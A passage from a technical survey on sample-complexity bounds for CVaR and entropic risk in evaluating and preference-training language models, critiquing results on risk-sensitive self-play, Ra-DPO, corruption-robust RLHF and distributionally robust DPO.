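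If the tail is a fraction a of all prompts, a sample of n prompts contains a·n tail prompts on average, so CVaR is about as hard to estimate as an ordinary mean from a·n prompts.

This also holds for losses that aren't pass/fail. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* proves it with the reweighting from the previous section, where the weights lie between 0 and 1/a and average 1. Let w be the weights that give the largest mean loss in the population, and let Y = wZ, so that the mean of Y is CVaR. The proof then needs two facts:

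- The average of w over the sample is close to 1, so the sample average of Y can exceed the measured CVaR by only a small percentage.
- Y is never more than 1/a, so the mean of Y² is at most CVaR/a. Inequalities based on the variance, such as Bernstein's, therefore give a margin of order √(CVaR/(an)) for the mean of Y.

For a fixed policy, standard versions of these inequalities give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

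$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a \le (1+e)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a\log(2/\delta)}{an}}, \qquad e = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{an}} + \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{3an}$$

where the hat marks the value measured on the sample. The unknown CVaR appears on both sides, but solving for it only requires the quadratic formula.

Suppose the measured CVaR is 0.1 at a = 0.1, on 1,000 prompts. With 95% confidence, the true value is then at most 0.27 by the sharper bound and at most 0.53 by the simpler one. With 10,000 prompts and a = 0.01, the sharper bound still gives 0.27, because a times the number of prompts is still 100, but the simpler bound is vacuous. With 1,000 prompts and a = 0.01, the estimate depends on only about ten prompts, and both bounds are vacuous.

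Brown published the first bounds of this kind in 2007, but they cover only continuous losses, not pass/fail scores. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* says one side of Brown's bound has a worse dependence on *a* than necessary, and credits Wang and Gao with correcting this in 2010.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, removed the continuity assumption. Their lower bound on CVaR is always tighter than Brown's for samples of more than three. Their upper bound, which matters more for safety, can be looser than Brown's but was significantly tighter in most of their tests. They report the same asymptotic rates as Brown, so the gain is in how tight the bounds are at a given n.

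*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) notes that an integral defining CVaR in the original paper used the wrong tail convention. As written, the integral averages the smallest losses instead of the largest. The paper's later expressions are unaffected, as far as Thomas knows.

A variance calculation also improves the entropic rate. In large samples, the standard error of measured entropic risk is at most sinh(γ/2)/(γ√n), which grows like $e^{\gamma/2}$ instead of $e^{\gamma}$. At γ = 5 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.04. The worst case is a policy that fails on about 0.7% of prompts. The large-sample approximation is rough here because the sample would contain only about seven failures.

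### When the same prompts choose the policy

The bounds above no longer apply if developers pick the policy with the lowest measured risk. Lee and colleagues bound the risk of a policy chosen this way for the family of optimised certainty equivalents, which includes CVaR and entropic risk.

Their bound depends on how flexible the set of candidate policies is, measured by its Rademacher average R. Each of the n prompts gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each policy's score is the average over the prompts of its loss times the sign. R is the expected value of the highest score in the set. A single fixed policy has R = 0, since the signs cancel on average. If the set contains, for every assignment of signs, a policy that fails on exactly the prompts with a plus sign, then R = 1/2.

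By their Theorem 4, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the chosen policy exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$\Lambda\left(4R + \frac{2\big(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here Λ is the steepest slope of the function φ that defines the risk measure. For CVaR, Λ is 1/a, and for entropic risk with losses between 0 and 1, it is $e^\gamma$. Risk sensitivity therefore multiplies both the complexity term and the sampling error. Similar constants appear in bounds for policies trained on risk-sensitive preference objectives.

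With 1,000 prompts, the second term is 0.25/a, so the bound is vacuous for tail fractions below about a quarter even if R is zero. A language model that could memorise its training prompts would have R near 1/2, which would make the bound vacuous for the mean loss too.

The compression argument of Zhu and colleagues can give a smaller margin to start from. It also works for the whole distribution of losses, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality has the same form as Hoeffding's. For a policy with a 7,726-bit description, 456,285 training prompts and one response to each, the margin is 0.077 for the mean loss and 0.77 for CVaR at a = 0.1.

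*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* extends the sharper rate to policies chosen from data. Let P and Q be a prior and a posterior, as in the bound of Tang and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average CVaR of policies drawn from Q is at most

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a + \sqrt{\frac{27\,\kappa\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a}{5an}} + 2e'\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_a + \frac{27\,\kappa}{5an}$$

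where $\kappa = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(J/\delta)$, $J$ is $\log_2(n/a)$ rounded up, and

$$e' = \sqrt{\frac{\log(J/\delta)}{2an}} + \frac{\log(J/\delta)}{3an}$$

The measured CVaR on the right is computed from each prompt's loss, averaged over Q. The sample size again enters mainly through the product an. Every term except the last is also proportional to the measured CVaR or its square root, so if training brings the measured CVaR down to zero, the bound falls as 1/(an) instead of 1/√(an). An older technique of McAllester's would give a margin of order √(KL(Q‖P)/(an)) however low the measured CVaR was.

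The next table applies both results at 95% confidence to a choice among 1,000 saved checkpoints, using 100,000 prompts. The chosen checkpoint has a measured CVaR of 0.1 in every row. The column for Lee and colleagues uses the inequality behind their theorem, which bounds the gap between measured and true risk for all candidates at once.

| Tail fraction | Upper limit from Lee and colleagues | Upper limit from the PAC-Bayes bound |
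|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | vacuous | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | vacuous | vacuous |

For such a choice, KL(Q‖P) is log 1,000, or about 7. The divergence can be far larger when training all the parameters of a large model. In the earlier example of a billion parameters it was 320 million, so at a = 0.1 the last term alone would stay above 1 until n reached about 17 billion.

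### Effects on the average loss

Developers may also want to know whether training for the worst cases harms the average. In their Theorem 7, Lee and colleagues bound the mean loss of the policy with the lowest measured risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the lowest mean loss of any candidate by at most

$$\frac{\Lambda}{2}\,\sigma + 4R + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(3/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss, across prompts, for the candidate with the lowest mean.

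The factor Λ no longer multiplies the complexity or sampling terms. If some candidate has almost no loss on any prompt, σ is close to zero and a small tail fraction weakens the guarantee very little on average. Otherwise the first term can be large. If the candidate with the lowest mean loss fails on 1% of prompts, σ is about 0.1, and at a = 0.1 the term is 0.5. The term stands in for the difference between that candidate's CVaR and its mean, which is only 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so it overstates the problem.

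The weights behind CVaR have a standard deviation of at most √((1 − a)/a), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, CVaR exceeds the mean by at most √((1 − a)/a) times σ. At a = 0.01 this factor is about 10, which is smaller than the 50 from Λ/2.

Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, to minimise CVaR within batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10. After about 40 passes through the data, its CVaR on test images became worse than that of a network trained on the average loss. Penalising the standard deviation of the loss gave similar or better results at the best point in training, and more stable results during training. The test shows that minimising the measured CVaR can be a poor way to minimise the true CVaR, but it used one small network, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

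### What no method can avoid

Better inequalities can't improve on the rate 1/√(an) without further assumptions. A policy that never fails has a CVaR of 0, and one that fails on a fraction a of prompts has a CVaR of 1, the largest possible difference. Yet in a test of 1/a prompts (1,000 for a = 0.001), the second policy has no failures about 37% of the time, and its results are then the same as the first policy's.

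Smaller differences take more prompts to detect. If one policy fails with probability a/2 and another with probability a/2 + 2ta, their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.5 + 2t. Any method that estimates CVaR to within t must distinguish the two policies, which takes on the order of 1/(at²) prompts. This lower bound matches the sharper upper bound up to constants.

As a approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss, which no finite sample can bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning. For any sample size, the proof uses a bad outcome so rare that the sample will probably miss it, even though it determines the largest possible loss.

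The same paper claims a higher cost for CVaR at positive tail fractions. It studies a system that makes a series of decisions and can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. Its objective is recursive, meaning that it applies CVaR at every step to the value of everything that follows. For S states, A actions and an effective horizon of H steps, Mortensen and Talebi state that finding a policy within t of the best one takes at least of order

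$$\frac{S A H^2}{a^2 t^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms. Their a is called τ. A 1/a² lower bound would match the 1/a² in the best known upper bound, which Deng, Khan and Zou published in 2025 together with a lower bound that grows only as 1/a.

However, the proof works only for tail fractions a of at least one third. It compares actions with slightly different probabilities of a good outcome, all close to (1 + a)/2. For their CVaRs to differ, a bad outcome must have a probability of at most a, which fails when a is below one third. At a = 0.1, the bad outcome has a probability of about 0.45. The worst tenth of cases is therefore all bad outcomes for every action, so the actions have the same CVaR and there is nothing to learn. Choosing probabilities that meet the condition gives a lower bound of order 1/a.

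The upper bound probably also improves. The proof in Mortensen and Talebi applies Hoeffding's inequality to values that don't depend on the samples. Using a variance-based inequality at that step should reduce the dependence on the tail fraction a from 1/a² to 1/a, at least for a fixed horizon, which would match the dependence for one-step prompts.

Recursive problems are still harder in other ways. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs only if two independent steps both go badly, each with probability 0.1. The loss has probability 0.01, so its ordinary CVaR at a = 0.1 is 0.1. Recursive CVaR is 1, because it takes the worst tenth of outcomes at the second step and then again at the first. Estimation errors also accumulate over the steps, and the learner needs samples for every action in every state. For entropic risk, the upper bounds grow exponentially with the product of γ and H.

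None of this applies to a preference-trained policy that receives one score for a complete response, because the task has only one step. It could become relevant if developers applied the risk measure to every token or to every turn of a conversation.

Bastani and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which an agent makes decisions over many steps but CVaR applies once, to the total reward. Their bound on the total shortfall during learning is proportional to 1/a. In a small simulated game where an agent crosses a frozen lake, learning tended to be slower at smaller tail fractions. This is consistent with the bound, but the experiment did not test whether the factor 1/a is necessary.

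### Choosing between two policies

In the worst case, estimating a CVaR to a given accuracy takes more prompts as the tail fraction shrinks. Choosing the better of two policies does not necessarily take more, and Lee and colleagues give an example (their Proposition 8) in which the choice becomes easier.

One policy has a loss of 0.5 on every prompt. The other has a loss of 1 with probability (1 + d)/2 and 0 otherwise, so its mean loss is higher by d/2. A developer who picks the policy with the lower measured CVaR makes a mistake only if the second policy fails on at most an/2 of the n prompts. The probability of this is at most

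$$\exp\left(-\frac{n(d + 1 - a)^2}{2}\right)$$

With d = 0.1 and 100 prompts, comparing means (a = 1) selects the worse policy about 18% of the time. The error rate falls to about 3% at a = 0.9 and to less than one in ten million at a = 0.5. The true difference between the policies is 0.05 in the mean and 0.5 in CVaR at a = 0.5. The second policy's measured CVaR also varies about half as much as its measured mean, because the measured CVaR is usually at its maximum of 1.

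The advantage depends on the constant policy being the better one. If the second policy failed with probability (1 − d)/2, it would have the lower mean. Comparing CVaRs at a = 0.5 would still favour the constant policy almost every time, which would be the wrong choice for a developer who cares about the mean.

With pass/fail losses, the tail fraction a often doesn't affect the choice, because dividing failure rates by a doesn't change their order. The exception is when both measured failure rates are above a. Both CVaRs are then 1, so the comparison is a tie.

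A smaller tail fraction can also make it harder to choose between policies. Suppose policy A has a loss of 1 on 0.5% of prompts and 0.1 on the rest, while policy B has a loss of 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. B has a much lower mean loss, about 0.01 against 0.10, and a test on 1,000 prompts will almost always show this. At a = 0.01, A is better, with a CVaR of 0.55 against 1. But the measured CVaRs depend on only about five failures for A and ten for B, and if the two tests use independent samples, B will have the lower measured CVaR about 12% of the time.

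## What is proved for policies trained on a risk-sensitive preference objective?

The bounds in the previous section apply to policies trained by any method, so they don't describe the effect of a risk-sensitive objective. Horwitz and colleagues analyse one such objective, treating preference training as a game between two policies in which each gives extra weight to the opponent's responses it does worst against. Their theorems cover how quickly training approaches the game's equilibrium, how much the equilibrium moves when the preference data change, and how many comparisons it takes to get close to it. All three results depend on a constant μ, which strong risk sensitivity can push below zero. The theorems are written for a single prompt, and the tail they refer to consists of responses, not prompts.

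### The preference game

For a fixed prompt, P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to response y′, and P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. In the ordinary game, known as Nash learning from human feedback, each policy maximises its average probability of winning minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

The risk-sensitive game replaces the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure. If the opponent plays π′, the value of response y is

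$$q(y;\pi') = 1 - \mathcal{R}_{y''\sim\pi'}\big[1 - P(y\succ y'')\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is CVaR or entropic risk, applied to the probability of losing. The paper calls the rule that turns π′ into these values the risk-adjusted preference operator. With CVaR, q is the mean probability of winning against the worst fraction a of the opponent's responses.

Suppose response A wins with probability 0.6 against every response the opponent gives. Response B wins with probability 0.9 against 80% of the opponent's responses and 0.1 against the rest. B has the higher average, 0.74, but with CVaR at a = 0.25, B's value falls to 0.26 while A's stays at 0.6.

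The paper's Definition 1 mixes two sign conventions. It requires a risk measure to fall when outcomes improve, but also to rise by c when every outcome improves by c, and no measure can do both. The formulas for CVaR and entropic risk in the appendix are consistent. Both rise when outcomes improve and give more weight to the worst outcomes, as q does here.

At equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing. Both policies are then the same and satisfy

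$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{q(y;\pi^*)/\beta}$$

This is the solution of the RLHF objective with q in place of the reward. However, q depends on π*, so training must search for a policy that satisfies the equation. In the example, with β = 0.1 and the opponent held fixed, using the average would multiply the odds of B over A by about 4 relative to the reference policy, while using CVaR would multiply the odds of A over B by about 30.

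Developers need to train only one policy, which plays against itself. Theorem 1 justifies this using the fact that both players apply the same risk measure to their own probability of winning. The proof assumes that the equilibrium is unique.

Risk sensitivity makes no difference if only two responses are possible. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7. If the opponent gives A, then A wins with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. If the opponent gives B, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. A's win probability is 0.2 higher in both cases, and these risk measures leave a constant difference unchanged.

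### The constant μ

Self-play can go round in circles, because changing the probability of one response changes the value of all the others. Let v be a small change in the policy, with entries that add up to zero, and let Jv be the resulting change in the values q. If v·Jv is positive, value shifts towards the responses that have just gained probability, and the change reinforces itself. Horwitz and colleagues define

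$$\bar\lambda = \max_{\pi,\;v}\; v\cdot J(\pi)\,v, \qquad \mu = \beta - 2\bar\lambda$$

where v has length 1. The KL penalty pulls the policy back with strength β, and μ measures how much of that pull remains. In the ordinary game, v·Jv is always zero, because the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1 and their effects cancel. So $\bar\lambda$ is 0 and μ equals β.

If μ is positive, the equilibrium is unique (Theorem 2). The paper also shows that extragradient training multiplies the distance to this equilibrium by about 1 − ημ per step, where η is the step size. Extragradient takes a trial step, computes the values against the policy it reaches, and uses those values for the real step.

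In self-play, risk can lower μ or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. The maximum that defines $\bar\lambda$ includes policies that use only two responses, and for these v·Jv is zero when probability moves between the two, so $\bar\lambda$ can't be negative. The paper's suggestion that some risk measures make $\bar\lambda$ negative, which would raise μ above β and improve every guarantee, therefore doesn't hold in self-play.

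Three responses are enough for risk to lower μ. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the policy almost always gives A. Now move a little probability from C to B. On average, B and C lose the same amount of value, since each meets B more often and C less often. With a risk measure, C loses much more. C nearly always wins, so a rare loss to B has a large effect, while B nearly always loses, so missing a rare win has little effect. The change reinforces itself, and working out v·Jv gives

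$$\bar\lambda \ge \frac{\cosh\gamma - \cosh(\gamma/2)}{\gamma} \;\;\text{(entropic risk)}, \qquad \bar\lambda \ge \frac{1}{4a} \;\;\text{(CVaR, } a<1)$$

At γ = 1, μ is positive only if β is above 0.83.

The paper's estimates of $\bar\lambda$ are unreliable. For small γ, the estimate is γs²/4, where s is the largest possible spread in average win probability between responses. In the cyclic game, s is 1, so the estimate is γ/4, but the true value is at least 3γ/8. With two responses, the estimate is positive although the true value is zero. For CVaR at a = 0.9, the paper's upper bound for the cyclic game is 0.11, but $\bar\lambda$ is at least 0.28.

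A positive μ is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, although the paper calls the threshold $\bar\lambda = \beta/2$ a fundamental boundary. One counterexample is the cyclic game with CVaR at a = 0.25 and a uniform reference policy over three responses. As long as every response's probability stays above 0.25, the worst quarter of opponents for each response consists entirely of the response that beats it. The values then don't change with the policy, so training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it for any β, including β below 2, where μ is negative.

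Estimating entropic risk from sampled opponents adds a further error. With one sampled opponent, the estimate is the probability of winning against that opponent, so it averages to the ordinary mean, with no risk adjustment. For response B in the earlier example, entropic risk at γ = 10 is 0.26, but estimates from eight sampled opponents average 0.36. More training steps don't remove this bias, and its effect on the final policy is proportional to 1/μ. Horwitz and colleagues propose estimating the bias during training and subtracting it. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

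### How far the equilibrium moves

Theorem 5 compares the equilibria of two games with slightly different preference probabilities. Let θ be a policy's logits, numbers whose exponentials are proportional to its probabilities. If q and q′ are the values in the two games, π′* is the second equilibrium, and μ is the smaller of the two constants, the theorem states that

$$\|\theta^*-\theta'^*\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu}\,\big\|q(\cdot\,;\pi'^*) - q'(\cdot\,;\pi'^*)\big\|$$

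The proof of Theorem 5 inserts the second equilibrium into the first game's equation, which then fails by exactly the difference between the two sets of values. A positive μ is supposed to imply that if this error is small, the two equilibria are close. But Theorem 2 establishes this for distances between policies, and the proof applies it to distances between logits.

The theorem fails even when the objective is not risk-sensitive. Suppose A beats B half the time, C always beats A and always loses to B, and β = 0.1. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of almost one half each, and C a negligible one. If the probability that A beats B rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the theorem bounds the change in the logits by 0.07, but they change by 0.22, mainly because C's logit rises. The policy hardly changes, since A's probability rises only to 0.525 and C's stays negligible.

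A bound on the change in the policy does hold, and a short argument proves it. Let S be the sum of the KL divergences between the two equilibria in both directions, and let ε be the largest difference between q and q′ for any response. Subtracting the two equilibrium equations and multiplying by the difference between the policies gives a term βS from the penalty. The dependence of the values on the policy offsets at most $\bar\lambda S$ of this, and the difference between the games contributes at most $\varepsilon\sqrt S$. Both limits follow from Pinsker's inequality. So $(\beta-\bar\lambda)S \le \varepsilon\sqrt S$, and since $\bar\lambda$ is never negative,

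$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi'^*) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\mu^2}$$

This is the paper's Proposition 2, which can replace Theorem 5 in the other theorems. In the example, it allows a divergence of 0.01, and the true divergence is about 0.001.

### The generalisation gap

Theorem 6 assumes that replacing one comparison in the training data changes the estimated values by at most ζ. By the stability result, the equilibrium policy then changes by an amount proportional to ζ/μ. The same kind of stability argument that Li and colleagues use then limits the expected gap to at most

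$$\frac{L\,\sqrt{|Y|}\;\zeta}{\sqrt2\,\mu}$$

where |Y| is the number of possible responses and L limits how quickly the loss can change with the policy. A second version holds with probability 1 − δ and adds logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/√N.

The loss in the theorem is the squared IPO error, so a small gap doesn't imply that the responses are good. The loss on each example is also based on a single opponent response, whereas a risk measure depends on the whole distribution of opponent responses. Averaging these losses therefore does not give the risk-adjusted loss that training is meant to minimise.

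The constant L contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ because a weak penalty allows some responses to become extremely unlikely, and the IPO error involves the logarithm of their probabilities. With β = 0.1, 100 possible responses, a uniform reference policy and no risk sensitivity, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁵ ζ. The paper's limit on the loss is about 14,000, so even if ζ were as small as 1/N, the bound would be vacuous with fewer than about 230 billion comparisons. For preference models that are deep networks, the paper's expected rate for ζ is only 1/√N.

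### Distance from the true equilibrium

Theorem 7 compares the equilibrium for the true preferences with the one computed from N comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_N) \;\lesssim\; \frac{M^2\,\log(|Y|/\delta)}{\mu^2 N}$$

where M is the largest factor by which the risk measure can increase the weight on an opponent's response, and ≲ leaves out constants. The proof bounds the bias in the estimated values, then their random error with Bernstein's inequality, and finally uses stability to turn the total into a bound on the policy.

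The 1/N rate, which the paper presents as fast, applies to a divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the corresponding guarantee on expected loss falls as 1/√N, the usual rate. The formula also leaves out a large factor. In an appendix on future work, Horwitz and colleagues say their analysis depends on |Y|³, and on β as 1/β², whereas a risk-neutral analysis achieves 1/β.

For CVaR, M is 1/a, so the factor M² is 1/a². In the paper's Theorem 19 this factor appears as 1/(1 − α)², where α is one minus the tail fraction, although the paper's definition of CVaR uses α for the tail fraction itself. For entropic risk, the factor is $e^{4\gamma}$. The table compares these factors with the smallest β that the condition μ > 0 could allow in the cyclic game.

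| Risk measure | Factor in the bound | β must exceed at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 |
| Entropic, γ = 1 | 55 | 0.83 |
| Entropic, γ = 2 | 3,000 | 2.2 |
| Entropic, γ = 5 | 490 million | 27 |
| Entropic, γ = 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2,200 |
| CVaR, a = 0.25 | 16 | 2 |
| CVaR, a = 0.125 | 64 | 4 |

To keep the same bound at the same μ, N must grow in proportion to the factor in the second column. There is also a minimum sample size. By Proposition 10, the estimated game has a positive μ once N passes a threshold, which scales as $e^{8\gamma}$ for entropic risk. That exponential is about 3,000 at γ = 1 and 8.9 million at γ = 2.

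### Does risk sensitivity require more comparisons?

Horwitz and colleagues claim that risk sensitivity adds no sample-complexity bottleneck. A simpler argument removes the factors in the table, which seem to contradict this claim. If every estimated preference probability is within ε of its true value, then so is every value q, because raising all the win probabilities by ε raises q by exactly ε, and smaller increases can't raise it by more. The same is true of decreases.

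Suppose developers spread N comparisons evenly over all pairs of responses and compute q exactly from the policy's own probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality for each pair, together with the stability bound, then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_N) \;\le\; \frac{|Y|^2\,\log(|Y|^2/\delta)}{4\,\mu^2 N}$$

This bound has no factor for risk, grows with |Y|² instead of |Y|³, and doesn't need the threshold in Proposition 10. If developers estimate q from sampled opponents instead, strong risk sensitivity requires more samples, but drawing them takes computation rather than human labels.

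Risk sensitivity still weakens the bound, but only through μ. With β = 0.1, raising $\bar\lambda$ from 0 to 0.04 lowers μ from 0.1 to 0.02, so the same bound requires 25 times as many comparisons. At $\bar\lambda$ = 0.05 the guarantee disappears. Weaker preferences make the condition easier to meet. If each response in the cyclic game won 60% of the time instead of always, the minimum β in the table would fall to about 0.4 for both γ = 10 and a = 0.25, which is still four times the β used in this example.

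Developers can avoid the condition by fixing the opponent. In the paper's DPO variant, the opponent is always the reference policy, so q doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The equilibrium equation becomes an explicit formula, and the bound above holds at any level of risk, with β in place of μ. The guarantee then concerns the worst match-ups against the reference policy's responses.

### Which tail the theorems cover

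In self-play, the policy's opponent is itself, so the tail in these theorems consists of the policy's own responses that are most often preferred to the one being evaluated. This tail is a poor measure of severity. If every possible response to a prompt is equally harmful and annotators are indifferent between them, each response wins half its comparisons, and q is 0.5 at every tail fraction, however severe the harm.

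None of the theorems covers prompts outside the training data. The samples in the stability proofs contain two responses and an opponent's response, but no prompt. According to the paper, the results extend to several prompts by treating each as its own game. With separate games, comparisons on one prompt provide no information about another, and a prompt with no comparisons has no guarantee.

The number of comparisons needed for each prompt is also high. For a prompt with three possible responses, no risk sensitivity and β = 0.1, the simpler bound above requires about 58,000 comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an expected loss within 0.1 of the equilibrium's. With 100 possible responses, it requires about 150 million.

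The paper's full training loss also allows a risk measure over prompts, which Appendix D.1 develops. The risk measure changes which prompts training prioritises but not the equilibrium for any prompt. The appendix gives no bound on the CVaR of the loss over prompts. Developers who want one can test the finished policy on fresh prompts and apply the previous section's bounds for fixed policies.

### Risk over tokens and over whole episodes

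*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) proposes Ra-DPO, a version of DPO that applies a risk measure at every token. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies CVaR over whole episodes when an adversary can flip some of the labels. In the table, C is the largest number of flipped labels, and the last column omits constants and logarithms.

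| Work | Risk measure | Main guarantee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | CVaR or entropic, over the opponent's responses | KL divergence from the equilibrium | M²/(μ²N) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nested CVaR or entropic, over tokens | A condition for policy improvement | none |
| Ni and Lai | CVaR, over the total reward of an episode | Total shortfall in CVaR during learning | (d/κ)√(N/a) + dC/(κa) |

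Ra-DPO subtracts a term from the implicit reward margin in the DPO loss, which becomes −log σ(βh − δ). The term δ is β times the difference between the rejected and preferred responses in

$$\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where z is a possible next token after the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and Φ is the risk measure. If Φ is the mean, this is a sum of KL divergences, one per token, and the loss is that of an earlier method called TDPO. The risk in question is that the policy drifts too far from the reference policy, which is separate from the risk of a harmful response.

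Lemma 3.3, the main theoretical result on improvement, compares a new policy with an old one. If the new policy's expected risk-adjusted advantage is nonnegative after every prompt and partial response, its risk-adjusted value, averaged over prompts, is at least as high as the old policy's. Checking this condition requires exact values for every partial response, including those to new prompts. The lemma does not account for sample size, so it gives no guarantee for a policy trained on N comparisons.

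As with the recursive CVaR described earlier, nesting can make a mild risk measure severe. Applying CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.95 at each token can multiply the weight on a particular sequence by up to 1/0.95 per step, or by up to 169 over 100 tokens.

Ni and Lai consider an agent that acts over several steps. After each episode, an annotator compares it once with a fixed reference episode, so N counts both episodes and comparisons. The total reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is at most 0.25.

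The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons whose features are rare in its data so far, because a false label does the most damage there. It sets the weight before it receives the label. It then chooses the policy with the highest CVaR consistent with the data so far.

Dividing the total shortfall by N gives the average shortfall per episode. Its statistical part scales as 1/√(aN), with the same dependence on the tail fraction a as the sharper CVaR bounds of the previous section. Its corruption part scales as 1/a, because an error in the estimated reward can fall entirely on the worst episodes, which CVaR weights by up to 1/a times the usual amount. Reducing a from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the statistical part by about 3 and the corruption part by 10.

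With d = 100, κ = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the statistical part is about 0.16 after 100 million comparisons, without the omitted constants and logarithms. The corruption part stays below 1 only if fewer than one label in 5,000 is flipped. The bound covers deliberate flips in the most damaging places, so it is much stricter than Im and Li's results for random label noise.

Unlike the game of Horwitz and colleagues, this setting could include new prompts. Every episode starts from the same state, but the first step could be a random draw of a prompt. CVaR would then apply to all prompt–response pairs pooled, and the learner could use the shared features to apply information from one prompt to another. The stated rate would hold only if the learner knew the prompt distribution and annotators compared responses to different prompts with a single reference prompt and response. If the learner doesn't know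 the distribution, the bound gains a term proportional to the number of possible states, which would include every possible prompt.

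## Which training methods target the worst prompts or groups?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a policy for the worst distribution in a set U around the training distribution:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\pi)\big]$$

Here z is a preference comparison and ℓ is usually the policy's DPO loss on it. The maximum shifts probability towards high-loss comparisons, and the minimum trains the policy on this reweighted distribution. CVaR is the case where U caps the density ratio at 1/a. As with the IPO error discussed earlier, the prompts with the highest ℓ may not be the most harmful.

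### Which prompts gain weight

The table applies three sets of distributions to the earlier list of ten losses. A total-variation ball of radius ρ contains the distributions reachable by moving a share ρ of the probability. In a KL ball, the worst distribution weights each case in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, and τ shrinks as the ball grows. The last row splits the losses into two groups, one with 0.9 and six zeros and the other with 0.4, 0.2 and one zero.

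| Set | Weight on 0.9 | On 0.4 | On 0.2 | On the zeros | Worst mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% each | 0.15 |
| Total-variation ball, radius 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% on five, 0 on two | 0.33 |
| KL ball, radius 0.27 | 36% | 13% | 9% | 6% each | 0.40 |
| Mixtures of two named groups | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% on one, 0 on six | 0.20 |

With named groups, the case with the largest loss gets no weight, because its group does better on average than the other.

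The radius determines how much a rare slice can grow. To cover the earlier shift from 0.1% to 5% of prompts, a KL ball needs a radius of about 0.15, and a total-variation ball needs a radius of 0.049. A total-variation ball of that size also contains distributions that put almost 5% of the probability on a single comparison.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It depends on a distance between individual comparisons, usually measured between their embeddings. Reweighting can only use comparisons in the data, but a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over slightly altered comparisons. It can therefore cover new wordings of familiar questions, but covering a distant topic would require a large radius.

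### Distributionally robust DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. The KL version, KLDPO, weights each comparison's DPO loss $\ell$ by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. At τ = 0.005, the smallest value in the paper's experiments, this gives a comparison about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower.

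The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big\|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\pi)\big\|^2}$$

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if the input changed slightly. The theory behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√N, so it covers only small shifts.

The guarantee concerns log-linear policies, in which training adjusts a weighted sum of d fixed features. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the robust loss in the population, and $\hat\theta$ those that minimise it on N comparisons. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

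$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{k}{g\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad k=\log(1+e^{4\beta B}),\quad g=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}$$

where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. The constant λ is a lower limit on how much the features of the two responses differ, in mean square, in every direction and under every distribution in the ball. KLDPO has a similar bound with an exponential constant. The distance itself shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

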